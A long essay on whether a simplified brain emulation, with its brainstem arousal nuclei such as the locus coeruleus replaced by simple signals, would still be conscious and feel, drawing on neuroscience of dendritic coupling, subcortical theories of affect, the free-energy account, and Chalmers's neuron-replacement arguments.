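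In 2020 Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum used light to excite the far ends of these dendrites in mice, and recorded whether the cell bodies fired. In awake mice they fired strongly. Under each of three anaesthetics they no longer fired in response, as if the two ends of the cell were disconnected. Blocking certain receptors for acetylcholine and glutamate had the same effect. Like most receptors for neuromodulators, these act through chemical reactions inside the cell. Silencing part of the thalamus also uncoupled the two ends. According to *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents*, such uncoupling interrupts the loops of activity between the cortex and the thalamus.

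We can add this coupling to the gain curve:

output = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(S + cD − θ)))

S is the sensory input near the cell body, D is the feedback input to the far end of the dendrite, and c is the strength of the coupling, from 0 to 1. With gain g = 20, threshold θ = 0.5, S = 0.4 and D = 0.2, the output is 0.12 when c = 0 and 0.88 when c = 1. If S falls to 0.1, the output is only about 0.02 even when c = 1, so in this example the feedback can amplify a sensory signal but can't replace it. Raising the gain would not imitate the coupling, because when c = 0 the feedback has no effect at any gain.

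Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, had already argued that these neurons explain why what we are conscious of depends on the state we are in. They predict that cortical processing without layer 5 pyramidal neurons will be unconscious. *It is time to combine the two main traditions* puts a similar idea into a formula, C = L × D, in which consciousness is the product of level and sensory data. (This D is not the dendritic input above.) If either factor is zero, there is no consciousness. On this account, arousal takes part in the same cellular event as the content of experience, which makes it a better candidate for a constituent of consciousness than if it only supplied power from a distance.

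Even so, the two factors remain distinct. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* (Phillips, Bachmann and Storm, 2018) also argues that both level and content depend on input to the upper dendrites, but it separates what a pyramidal cell transmits information about from the level of arousal, which nuclei below the cortex control. A defender of Koch could accept every result about dendrites and still say that the arousal systems enable the coupling and the coupled cells supply the experience.

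It is also uncertain whether uncoupling makes anaesthetised animals unconscious. Anaesthetics have many other effects. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes experiments in which high concentrations of isoflurane, one of the drugs that uncouple these cells, reduced the rat thalamus's sustained responses to whisker movements to brief initial bursts. Ketamine also uncouples the cells, yet people often report vivid dreams after ketamine anaesthesia. Either the uncoupling is less complete in people than in Suzuki and Larkum's mice, or some experiences do not require the coupling.

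In 2023, Jaan Aru, Matthew Larkum and James Shine drew on this research to argue that present-day AI is unlikely to be conscious. They said that large language models lack a body's contact with the world and key features of the system formed by the cortex and thalamus. They also suggested that consciousness might depend on processes inside living cells, which computer models leave out, and on an organism's need to keep itself alive. They were discussing existing AI, not emulations, which would include the cortex and thalamus by design. Their suggestion about living cells is the one that could still count against an emulation being conscious. If the chemical reactions that couple a dendrite to its cell body matter in their own right, a number that has the same effect on firing will not be enough for consciousness.

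Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of. They would reply that the reactions matter because they let feedback influence the cell, so anything that changed c by the right amount at the right time would work just as well. Many functionalists support this with a thought experiment in which someone replaces a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that do the same job. If the reactions turned out to do more, such as changing how the cell responds hours later, a functionalist could add those effects to the model. Aru, Larkum and Shine could answer that a list of effects, however long, only describes a living cell. Suzuki and Larkum's experiment can't settle this, because it measured what the receptors do to a cell's firing, and both sides can accept the result.

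A builder who sides with the functionalists still has to include the dendrites. The neurons in the fruit fly simulation are single points, and the drug models average the activity of whole regions. Neither kind of model separates a cell's feedback from its other input, so there is no coupling between the two for a global setting to control.

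## Do the brainstem systems help to make up feeling itself?

Jaak Panksepp, Bjorn Merker, Antonio Damasio and Mark Solms have each argued that feeling begins below the cortex. If any of them is right, some brainstem activity is itself part of feeling, so an emulation could reproduce all of the brainstem's effects on the cortex and still lack feeling. They disagree about which activity that is, so replacing the locus coeruleus and the raphe nuclei with simple signals would remove something different on each account.

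### Four accounts of where feeling comes from

Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, held that all mammals inherit a set of emotion circuits below the cortex. He wrote their names in capitals (SEEKING, LUST, FEAR, RAGE, PANIC/GRIEF, CARE and PLAY) to distinguish them from the everyday words. *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (Solms and Friston, 2018) traces some of these circuits. The FEAR circuit runs from the amygdala through the hypothalamus to the periaqueductal grey in the midbrain. It signals mainly with glutamate, and several peptides adjust it. The PANIC/GRIEF circuit, which responds to separation from a caregiver, runs from the anterior cingulate cortex to the periaqueductal grey and uses mainly opioids. SEEKING, the urge to explore, depends on dopamine from the ventral tegmental area.

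In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), Merker starts from the problem of how an animal chooses what to do when it has many needs, sees many things it could approach or avoid, and has only one body to act with. Merker proposes that a system reaching from the roof of the midbrain to the hypothalamus brings together the animal's needs, possible targets and possible actions, and that this system is essential to consciousness. Its main parts include the periaqueductal grey, where signals of need converge, and the superior colliculi, which map the surroundings. On this proposal, the cortex supplies more elaborate contents for the system to work on.

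Damasio thinks that feelings begin with the body. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the nucleus tractus solitarius, a region in the lowest part of the brainstem that forms a map of the organs. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, point out that about 80 per cent of the nerve's fibres in mammals lack insulating myelin, so chemicals in the surrounding tissue can alter their signals. Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, conclude that feelings come from the mingling of the body and the nervous system, not just from the nervous system.

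*Précis of The Hidden Spring* (Solms, 2021) argues that the arousal produced by the reticular activating system and the periaqueductal grey is itself affect. In this account, the periaqueductal grey ranks the body's needs, and the animal feels only the top-ranked one. The reticular activating nuclei then adjust the gain of forebrain neurons to help the animal meet that need.

The last column of the table is an inference from each theory.

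| Account | What an emulation would need in order to feel | What is lost if simple signals replace the locus coeruleus and raphe |
|---|---|---|
| Panksepp | The emotion circuits, including the periaqueductal grey and dopamine cells | Some control over how strongly the circuits respond |
| Merker | The midbrain and hypothalamic system that chooses between actions | Some influences on which need or action wins |
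| Damasio | The body, the nerves that report on it and the nuclei that map it | Part of the route by which the body's state affects the rest of the brain |
| Solms | Something that ranks needs and adjusts gain to suit them | Part of feeling itself, unless the signals do the same job |

The table assumes that the builder replaces only the cells that make noradrenaline and serotonin. The dorsal raphe sits inside the periaqueductal grey, so replacing all the tissue in that area would damage a structure that the theories of Panksepp, Merker and Solms all rely on.

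The old brainstem cuts pose a difficulty for Damasio's account. The cats that stayed awake after Batini and colleagues' tilted cut through the pons had lost the connection between the forebrain and the nucleus tractus solitarius, which lies below the pons. The map in that nucleus therefore can't be necessary for being awake. The cats may still have felt less than before. They also had not lost all contact with their bodies, because parts of the forebrain sense the blood's chemistry directly.

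### Children born with almost no cortex

The best-known evidence that the brainstem can produce feeling comes from children with hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which fluid fills most of the space where the cerebral hemispheres would normally be. In 1999 Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four such children and judged all four to be conscious. Merker later joined an internet group for parents and carers and read more than 26,000 of its messages. In 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were aged ten months to five years, and filmed four hours of the children's behaviour.

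In Merker's description, which Solms quotes at length, the children smiled and laughed, and they cried or arched their backs when upset. A familiar adult could lead a child from smiling to giggling and then to great excitement. Some children preferred particular toys or tunes, and some seemed to have learned to kick hanging trinkets to make a noise. They also had absence seizures, in which they temporarily stopped responding. Merker thinks these seizures are strong evidence that the children were otherwise conscious, but a seizure could interrupt a child's responses whether or not the child had been feeling anything.

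Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, reply that these children still have some cortex. The usual cause of their condition is probably a blockage of both carotid arteries late in the first trimester. Other arteries are by then beginning to supply the back of the brain, so most case reports describe some surviving occipital cortex, and often remnants elsewhere. The one published PET scan of such a patient, a 16-year-old, showed the occipital and frontal remnants taking up glucose, which suggests that they were working.

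The surviving tissue weakens the case for a conscious brainstem, but it isn't an obvious source of laughter or distress. Occipital cortex mainly handles vision, and these children usually show no electrical response to visual stimuli. Ing and colleagues suggest that the damage has cut the pathways from the eyes. An isolated patch of visual cortex does little to support theories that place feeling in the prefrontal cortex or the insula. The frontal remnant in the PET scan would support them more, but that is a single patient. Answering the objection would require scanning a child who behaves as Merker describes and finding no active cortex.

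Ing and colleagues also point out that a brain injured before birth can reorganise itself in ways that an adult's brain cannot. This is a serious problem for applying the evidence to emulations, which would probably copy adults. Merker accepts that massive damage to both sides of an adult's cortex typically leads to a vegetative state. He attributes this to disruption of brainstem mechanisms that normally receive input from the cortex. If so, the adult brainstem has come to depend on the cortex, and what a child's brainstem can do alone is a poor guide to what an adult's can do.

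Animals show a similar pattern. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still climb, swim, play, eat and defend themselves, according to Solms. They can mate, and the females can raise pups, though not as well as normal mothers. These rats also lost their cortex early, so their brains may have adapted. Solms and Friston add that animals without a cortex become more emotional. But the cortex normally restrains many responses, so an animal that lacks one might growl or flee more readily without feeling more anger or fear.

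### Feelings after damage to the insula

Adults with brain damage can describe their feelings, so researchers don't have to guess them from behaviour. Many neuroscientists have linked feelings to the insula, a fold of cortex that receives information about the body. In *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, Damasio, Damasio and Tranel found that feelings can survive the destruction of the insula on both sides of the brain. They propose that structures below the cortex provide basic feelings, while the cortex mostly connects those feelings to decisions and imagination.

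Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues tested a patient who had also lost much of the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala (*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, 2015). Brain scans of healthy people had suggested that these regions produce the unpleasantness of pain, but the patient was still aware of pain as an emotional experience. However, Berthier and colleagues (1988) described six people who, soon after a stroke affecting the insula on one side, could feel pain but did not react to it emotionally. Their strokes often extended beyond the insula, and they had had less time to recover than the 2015 patient.

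These cases are strong evidence against the idea that the insula alone produces feeling. They don't rule out the cortex as a whole, because no patient had lost all of it. The University of Iowa's article *New study points to a complex, diffuse patchwork of brain pathways* describes Patient R, who remained self-aware although he was missing most of the regions usually thought necessary for self-awareness. The remaining tissue in those regions was abnormal and largely disconnected, so it probably didn't produce his self-awareness, but other parts of his cortex could have. An emulation's builder can conclude that feeling doesn't depend on a detailed insula, but not that a detailed brainstem would be enough to produce it.

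### Stimulation and mood drugs

If the brainstem makes up feeling, stimulating it should produce feelings, and it does. Solms says that people without psychiatric illness report intense emotions when surgeons stimulate the periaqueductal grey or individual reticular activating nuclei, and that the emotions last as long as the current. Solms and Friston say that stimulating the periaqueductal grey produces the most intense emotional experiences known. Solms's example is a patient, described by Blomstedt and colleagues in 2008, who suddenly became suicidally depressed during surgery. The electrode was in the substantia nigra, as in the case of sudden depression that Coppola describes. The substantia nigra isn't part of the periaqueductal grey, and neither Panksepp nor Solms makes it the centre of sadness.

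The speed of these changes shows that the midbrain can cause strong feelings without any frightening or sad event. But a current also spreads along fibres to other regions, including the cortex, and someone who thinks feeling arises in the cortex would expect the midbrain to influence it powerfully. PET scans have the same limitation. In a study that Damasio led in 2000, people experiencing strong emotions had increased activity in the upper brainstem and reduced activity in parts of the cortex. This fits Solms's theory, but a region can be more active because it causes a feeling, or responds to one, without being where the feeling occurs.

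Evidence from psychiatric drugs bears more directly on the nuclei that a builder would replace. Solms notes that many antidepressants act on serotonin and that antipsychotics act on dopamine, and he links anxiety drugs to noradrenaline (but many common ones, such as the benzodiazepines, act on GABA). Drugs that alter these three chemicals can change a person's mood without changing how awake they are, which suggests that the chemicals do more than set the level of consciousness.

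Some people who take antidepressants that raise serotonin report emotional blunting, in which both distress and pleasure become fainter. They can still think, see and hold a conversation, so this is not a general loss of consciousness. Depression itself can dull emotions, so it is hard to know how much of the blunting comes from the drug. Even so, blunting suggests that a poorly chosen serotonin setting might weaken an emulation's every feeling while leaving it alert and articulate.

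The drugs don't show where feeling takes place. An antidepressant acts wherever serotonin cells release their transmitter, in the cortex as well as the brainstem. Antidepressants also change serotonin signalling within hours but usually take weeks to lift mood, so mood can't simply be the current level of serotonin. The slow improvement probably depends on changes in the cells that receive serotonin, which an emulation would also have to reproduce.

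### Does dependence on the brainstem show that it generates feeling?

Solms relies heavily on the finding that small lesions in the upper brainstem can abolish consciousness altogether, while much larger lesions of the cortex remove only particular abilities or contents of consciousness. He infers that the cortex gets its consciousness from the brainstem, which is conscious in its own right.

The lesions don't show that the brainstem helps to make up feeling. Turning off the gas main puts out every burner in a kitchen, while breaking one burner leaves the others lit, but the flames are still at the burners. People who favour cortical theories already accept that the brainstem is necessary, as Ing and colleagues note, but they deny that it is sufficient.

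Solms's argument therefore depends on evidence of feeling in children with hydranencephaly and in animals without a cortex, and this evidence is disputed. If a child with no working cortex has feelings, the structures that remain are enough to produce them, and the comparison of lesions adds little. If not, the comparison shows only that the brainstem is necessary for feeling.

The comparison between brainstem lesions and cortical removals is also uneven. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper removed parts of the cortex from epilepsy patients who were awake under local anaesthetic. Merker reports that they drew on 750 operations and never saw such a removal interrupt a patient's consciousness. But even the patients who lost the most cortex kept a great deal of it. A lesion that disables the whole brainstem arousal system should be compared with the loss of the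 whole cortex, which in adults typically leads to a vegetative state.

Solms and Friston go further and say that damaging the raphe, the locus coeruleus and the ventral tegmental area together abolishes consciousness. But a stroke large enough to destroy all three would also destroy much else. Animals stayed awake after combined lesions of their noradrenaline, serotonin and brainstem acetylcholine cells, although those lesions spared the dopamine cells. So there is little reason to think consciousness arises in these particular nuclei, even if it arises in some other part of the brainstem.

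Penfield and Jasper were more cautious than Solms. They thought that a system in the upper brainstem coordinates the hemispheres and is essential to consciousness, but that it cannot work independently of the cortex, so consciousness arises from the two working together. Every lesion Solms cites is compatible with this view. It would be the least convenient result for anyone building an emulation, because neither a detailed cortex nor a detailed brainstem would be enough without the other.

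### LeDoux and Brown's reply

LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, hold that fear arises only when the cortex represents the person as being in danger. In their theory, a network that includes prefrontal, parietal and insular cortex produces both fear and other conscious experiences, depending on its inputs. They call the subcortical circuits that respond to threats "defensive survival circuits" rather than fear circuits.

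They give four reasons for separating the survival circuits from the feeling. People's reports of fear match their behaviour and bodily reactions poorly. Threatening pictures that people don't consciously see can activate the amygdala and make the body react, but people report no fear. The same happens in patients with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex and respond to things in part of their visual field without consciously seeing them. Damage to the amygdala weakens people's bodily responses to threats, but they can still feel fear.

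These are good reasons not to treat amygdala activity as fear. They count less against Solms or Merker, who rely mainly on the midbrain. A picture flashed too briefly to see might activate the amygdala without affecting the periaqueductal grey enough to cause a feeling, and a patient with no amygdala still has a periaqueductal grey. They count more against Panksepp, because his FEAR circuit includes the amygdala, though he could say that the rest of the circuit is enough for fear.

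LeDoux and Brown also rely on what people say. They argue that nonverbal behaviour can show that an animal is awake, and even thinking, but not that it has an experience. Talking about a feeling requires the cortex, though, so a person would deny having any feelings that occurred in the brainstem and never reached the cortical systems for speech and memory. LeDoux and Brown would say that science can't check for such feelings. That doesn't show that the feelings don't exist, though it is a reason to be cautious about claiming that they do.

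Part of the disagreement is about words. A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* criticizes LeDoux and Brown for refusing to call a state an emotion unless it includes an abstract representation of oneself. It argues that all mammals share basic feelings whose tone is set before thought elaborates on them. An animal might therefore be in a very unpleasant state without being able to think "I am in danger". For someone deciding how to build an emulation, whether that state feels bad matters more than whether it is called fear.

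*Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness*, a 2023 review, reports broad agreement among cognitive theories of emotion that no subcortical circuit is sufficient for emotional experience as humans know it. If these theories are right, an emulation with a detailed cortex could replace the arousal nuclei without losing feeling, as long as the replacements gave the cortex the information it needs.

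### Free energy and felt uncertainty

Solms and Friston's mathematical theory of feeling starts from the fact that a living thing must keep certain quantities within limits. A person's core temperature, for example, has to stay between about 36.5 and 37.5 °C. The brain can't observe the body directly, so it predicts the signals it should receive if all is well and compares these with the signals that arrive. The difference is the prediction error, e.

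A large error matters less if the signal is unreliable. Solms and Friston call the confidence given to a signal its precision, ω, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. For a single signal, leaving out a constant, the free energy is

F = ½(ωe² − ln ω)

Free energy (F) measures how badly the brain's predictions fit what it senses, taking into account reliability, or precision. Suppose the error is 2. With a precision of 1, F is 2. Reducing the precision to 0.25 lowers F to about 1.19, but reducing it to 0.1 raises F to about 1.35. F is lowest when the precision is 1/e², where e is the error, so the best precision falls as errors grow. For an error of 0.5, the best precision is 4, which gives an F of about −0.19.

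The brain can reduce its free energy in three ways. It can act, so that its sensations come to match its predictions. It can change its predictions. Or it can adjust the precision, according to the rule

dω/dt = ½(1/ω − e²)

If an error of 2 persists, ω drifts towards 0.25. Solms and Friston associate consciousness with this third process. On their account, affect is the adjustment of confidence in signals about the body's needs. Growing uncertainty feels bad, and growing confidence feels good. The feeling fades once the body has what it needs.

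Solms illustrates this with someone trying to escape from a burning building. Breathing normally needs no attention, because reflexes keep the blood's oxygen and carbon dioxide in balance. In a room full of smoke, the reflexes fail, and the person cannot reliably predict which way to go. The feeling of suffocation grows stronger or weaker as they move, and they use it to choose a direction.

Equating bad feelings with uncertainty may seem odd, since someone can be sure that a headache will last all evening and still suffer from it. Solms and Friston could reply that the relevant confidence is about whether the body will return to the state it needs, and that this confidence stays low however predictable the pain is. But then "felt uncertainty" means something closer to expecting failure than to ordinary doubt.

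Precision corresponds to the gain of the neurons that signal errors, and the arousal nuclei adjust that gain through neuromodulators. So on this theory, the g in the gain curve is close to the physical basis of feeling, even though builders might use it simply to make a model behave as if it were awake.

### What the theory requires of a simple signal

Solms and Friston say it is easy to imagine an organism or machine whose precisions are set so that it responds to errors automatically, and that much of the human nervous system works this way without consciousness. The theory therefore implies that an emulation with every precision fixed would feel nothing, however well it behaved. Solms thinks that perception becomes conscious only through affect, so on his view the emulation would not consciously see or think either. Fixing only noradrenaline and serotonin would have a smaller effect, because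 dopamine, acetylcholine and fast signals could still adjust the gain of many neurons.

A feedback signal could do much better, but only if the right things controlled it. A signal that rises with any loud noise would track surprise, but not whether the emulation's needs were being met. The signal could instead depend on the error in a need, as in the rule for ω, which uses that error to adjust confidence. That rule is itself a feedback signal, and a builder could write it in one line of code.

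The rule's simplicity also creates a problem for the theory, because some engineered filters already follow it. They estimate a sensor's reliability from its recent errors and weight its readings accordingly, yet hardly anyone thinks that the filter in a satellite navigation system has feelings. Solms and Friston don't claim that every such system has feelings like ours, and they concede that evolution might have found an unconscious way to do the same job. For a system to have feelings, they also require that it act to keep itself in existence and that the errors concern its own needs.

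Solms adds that the needs must be separate. Suppose one emulation has a thirst of 0.8 and a fear of 0.1, and another has a thirst of 0.1 and a fear of 0.8. A single arousal signal that added the two would be 0.9 in both, although the first emulation needs water and the second needs to escape. An emulation therefore requires at least one channel for each need, plus some way of selecting which need is felt. These channels differ from those a builder might use to represent groups of cells within a nucleus, because one nucleus might serve several needs and one need might involve several nuclei.

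Solms thinks thirst and fear feel different because needs that can't be added together must differ in quality, not just in amount. That explains why an animal has to tell these needs apart. But a car has separate gauges for fuel and engine temperature, which can't be added together either, and it doesn't feel hunger or heat. Separate channels may be necessary for different feelings, but they aren't enough to produce feeling.

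### An agent with three needs

In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), Solms, Grimbly and colleagues describe a program they are building to meet these conditions. Hodson and colleagues published an early version of its design in 2025. The agent lives in a simple virtual world and has three needs, which it must meet separately to survive. One part of the software simulates the agent's body and surroundings. The agent receives only limited observations from this part and sends back only its actions, so it has to infer the state of its body.

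At each moment, the agent prioritizes one need, taking into account the state of its other needs and the opportunities around it. Solms and colleagues compare this to a full bladder during a long lecture, which people often notice only when the lecture ends and they can do something about it. The agent adjusts its confidence in its plan for meeting the prioritized need as events unfold. It handles the other two needs with routine plans and fixed confidence levels. The design therefore uses fixed confidence levels only for needs that the agent isn't supposed to be feeling at the time.

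They argue that a system like this may plausibly have feelings, and that its mechanism matters more than its behavior. The present version is less convincing because, as they explain in a footnote, the agent doesn't represent its own uncertainty. It responds to new observations, and its uncertainty is just a property of its beliefs. If feeling means registering how uncertain one is, it is unclear what in the agent does this.

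The project shows how little Solms's theory requires of a brainstem. The agent has no neurons, noradrenaline or serotonin. By this standard, an emulation might feel if a small program replaced the arousal nuclei, as long as the program ranked several needs and kept adjusting the emulation's confidence that it could meet the most urgent one. An emulation with a perfect copy of every cell in the locus coeruleus could still lack feeling if it had no simulated body whose needs those cells could respond to.

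Damasio's account is more demanding. If feelings come from the mingling of nerves and flesh, a builder would have to simulate the body's chemistry and its effects on uninsulated nerve fibres, not just a hunger level between 0 and 1. Singer and Damasio say that current AI is poorly suited to this because it copies the fast, discrete signals of perception and language better than the slow, graded signals of the body. They accept that digital systems can imitate graded signals, though this often takes a lot of computation. But if the living tissue itself is essential, no amount of computation would be enough.

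The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a view of that kind in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, arguing that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. According to Solms and colleagues, Seth allows that robots might be conscious if they had to maintain their own energy supply and physical structure. An emulation in a data centre would not obviously qualify, because its simulated body could run out of food while the computer kept running. On Seth's view, the builder might therefore have to give the computer itself needs of this kind.

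## Could anyone tell whether a simplified emulation still feels?

Theories of feeling disagree about what a builder can leave out, so it would help to test a finished emulation for feeling. Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so the builder would have to rely on a philosophical argument that some replacements can't change experience, and on indirect evidence from the emulation's speech and behavior and its simulated brain's response to interference.

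### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that experience depends on functional organisation, the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts. If two systems have the same organisation in fine enough detail, they have the same experiences, even if one consists of neurons and the other of silicon chips. "Fine enough" means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. The "fading qualia" argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience) runs as follows:

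1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain, with the same organisation, had no experience.
2. We could get from the person to the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does exactly the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changed.
3. Along the way, experience would either vanish at a single step or fade gradually.
4. It is implausible that it would vanish at a single step, because swapping one neuron would then switch off a whole field of experience.
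5. If it faded, someone halfway through might feel only a twinge while complaining of a throbbing headache. They would be conscious and rational, but wrong about almost everything they felt.
6. That is also implausible, so the copy does have experiences.

This leaves open whether the copy's experiences are the same as the person's. The "dancing qualia" argument addresses that:

1. Suppose that the copy saw blue where the person sees red.
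2. Somewhere in the series there must be two brains that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences.
3. Take the chips that make the difference and install them in the first brain as a backup for the neurons they copy, with a switch between the two.
4. Flipping the switch would turn the person's experience from red to blue and back.
5. The person could not notice, because everything involved in noticing works the same way in both positions.
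6. It is implausible that someone paying full attention could miss such a change, so the copy's experiences are the same.

Chalmers presents these as arguments about what is plausible, not as proofs. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) offers one reply. If someone gradually replaced the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, at some point it would be indeterminate whether the statue was still a bronze of Aristotle, but it would never become a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, if experience is a pattern of brain activity, a half-silicon brain might be neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious. Nobody would then be having a faint headache and mistaking it for a severe one. This reply matters more for a complete emulation than for a person with an artificial locus coeruleus, because that person's brain would clearly still count as a brain.

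### From exact copies to one number

The argument can be applied to the locus coeruleus of a living person. In the first stage, chips replace its neurons one at a time. Each chip has to respond to the same inputs as the original cell, release the same noradrenaline and peptides from the same places, and change with use in the same way. The nucleus is so small that a single switch could pass control between the original and its copy and stay far below Chalmers's limit of a tenth. If the person's dread came and went as the switch flipped, they could not notice it. Anyone who finds that implausible should accept that the copy preserves feeling. This holds even if Solms is right that adjusting the gain of other neurons is part of feeling, because the chips make the same adjustments.

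In the second stage, the builder merges the copies into one number. Suppose for simplicity that the nucleus has two cells with outputs x₁ and x₂, and that the noradrenaline reaching some region is

N = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the two cells' connections to it. If the builder replaces both outputs with their average, the error in N is

½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)

The error is zero if the region receives equally from both cells or if the cells always fire together. Otherwise it can be large. For example, if only the first cell supplies the amygdala (w₁ = 1) and the cells' outputs are 0.9 and 0.1, the amygdala should receive 0.9 but gets 0.5.

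In Su and colleagues' mice, a merged signal would have represented the cells' shared response to a cue fairly well, but not their differing responses when a mouse changed its choice. Merging would leave the organisation intact only if cells that supply a region unequally fired together in every situation the emulation might meet, including untested ones.

If merging changes what the rest of the brain does, Chalmers's argument doesn't settle whether the emulation still feels, because it assumes that the organisation stays the same. Chalmers points out that experience often fades when functioning changes too, as it does when someone falls asleep. It would not be bizarre for a merged emulation's feelings to fade along with some of its responses. But the feelings might also survive, since drinking coffee changes how a brain functions without abolishing feeling.

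Merging the cells two at a time doesn't help, because even if each merger makes a negligible difference, the differences can add up. A series of exact copies avoids this problem because it introduces no differences.

The argument does apply to the second stage if the merged signal preserves every functional difference that matters to experience. Chalmers allows that a description coarser than single neurons might be detailed enough. If nothing outside the locus coeruleus ever depended on which of its cells had fired, losing that information could never affect what the emulation noticed or said, and the argument would still hold. But a builder can't tell from the argument which differences matter, and would have to do the neuroscience before using it to justify a particular simplification.

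### Chemistry, metabolism and life

Exact copies may be impossible in any case. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the brain's metabolism and its information processing cannot be separated. For example, ATP carries energy inside cells, but neurons and supporting cells called astrocytes also use it as a signal. Nitric oxide spreads between cells without crossing a synapse. In fruit flies, astrocytes directly control some behaviours, including startle responses. A chip that copied only a neuron's spikes would leave out these processes.

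Chalmers would include supporting cells among the parts to be copied if they turned out to matter. Cao doesn't dispute that an exact copy would have the same experiences, but questions whether one could be made from other materials. Software has a similar problem, because simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. A functionalist can reply that an emulation needs to reproduce the proteins' effects, which may be much simpler than their movements. For example, in Bacon and colleagues' hippocampal slices, a long chain of reactions left a neuron needing less charge to fire.

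Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, objects to the idea of an exact functional copy, because two systems are only ever similar to some degree, for instance in their timing. Responding also changes how a living cell responds later, while engineers design computer parts to change as little as possible. As chips replaced neurons, the person would behave more and more differently, so we would have no reason to assume that their experience stayed the same. The wider theory behind this objection places the basis of experience in metabolism. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that this theory fails, largely because of how metabolism is divided into modules.

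Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, so the same neuron can respond to the same input in a range of ways, and a copy only has to stay within that range. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, replies that the differences compound over time. That is true, but two runs of the same living brain with different noise would also drift apart, and we wouldn't conclude that either run lacked feeling. Noise is a weaker justification for simulating a nucleus as a single unit, because when two groups of its cells regularly respond differently to a threat, averaging them errs in the same direction every time.

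Anil Seth raises a more basic objection in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. On his view, conscious AI becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like.

Functionalists would reply, as they do to Aru, Larkum and Shine, that a modeller can include whatever metabolism does to neurons. If metabolism changes experience without changing anything the neurons do, people's experiences could come and go without their noticing, which Chalmers finds very implausible. Experiments on emulations can't resolve this, because both sides could expect the same behaviour from the same program. But Seth's objection gives a builder no reason to prefer a detailed model of the locus coeruleus to a simple one, since modelling every cell in software would not make the computer alive.

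### What the emulation would say

The obvious test is to ask, but a report that nothing has changed wouldn't show whether the emulation still feels. Chalmers thinks there would be no point in performing the experiment of switching a real person between neurons and silicon chips, because we know they would report that nothing had changed. Someone who believes that silicon can't feel would predict the same report, since the chips control speech exactly as the neurons did.

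A merged emulation's reports are more useful because it could report either no change or a loss. It might say that it feels as before simply because its speech circuits are unchanged. The person spent decades learning to say "I'm frightened" when in danger, and the emulation's cortex would have the same habit, whether or not anything now felt frightening. Or the emulation might notice a loss, and say that it knows the house is on fire but can't seem to care.

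Suppose an emulation that still feels has a 90 per cent chance of saying that nothing has changed, and one that has lost its feelings has a 60 per cent chance of saying so. If we start at 50 per cent, a report of no change raises the probability that the emulation feels only to 60 per cent, while a report of loss lowers it to 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but a report of no change probably is the weaker evidence, because old habits would tend to produce it even if the feelings were gone.

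Sincere reports can also be wrong. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets such cases aside because these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas the person halfway through replacement reasons as well as ever. In a reply that Mogensen discusses, Ned Block says that this person's introspection is plainly misfiring, and that calling it healthy merely because it functions as before begs the question. This worry is greater for a merged emulation than for an exact copy, because the merger could damage the circuits the emulation uses to examine its own feelings. It might then lose a feeling and be unable to tell, or keep the feeling and wrongly report its loss.

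People with emotional blunting show that someone can notice that their feelings have become fainter and describe the change clearly. But they are an imperfect guide to emulations, because their arousal nuclei still work. They usually have some feeling left, which may be why they notice the loss or find it upsetting, and they can compare their present state with memories that their own brains formed normally. Anyone whose feelings faded without their noticing would also be missing from the data.

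### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Behaviour is weak evidence too, especially if the builder has trained the emulation to behave correctly. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), researchers at the University of Washington connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a simulated fruit fly's body. The worm has 302 neurons and no legs. The researchers kept the worm network fixed and used reinforcement learning to train artificial networks between it and the body until the limbs realistically reproduced the movements of a walking fly.

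The study appeared two weeks after Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. The study was meant to show that realistic movement doesn't prove that the underlying brain model is right. All the learning happened in the added networks, and the researchers suggest that a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's.

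The journal's reviewers pointed out that the researchers had not tested that suggestion. They wanted to see the same training with the worm's connections shuffled. Worm crawling and fly walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm. One reviewer also asked whether the researchers could have discovered from the results alone that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known it from the start.

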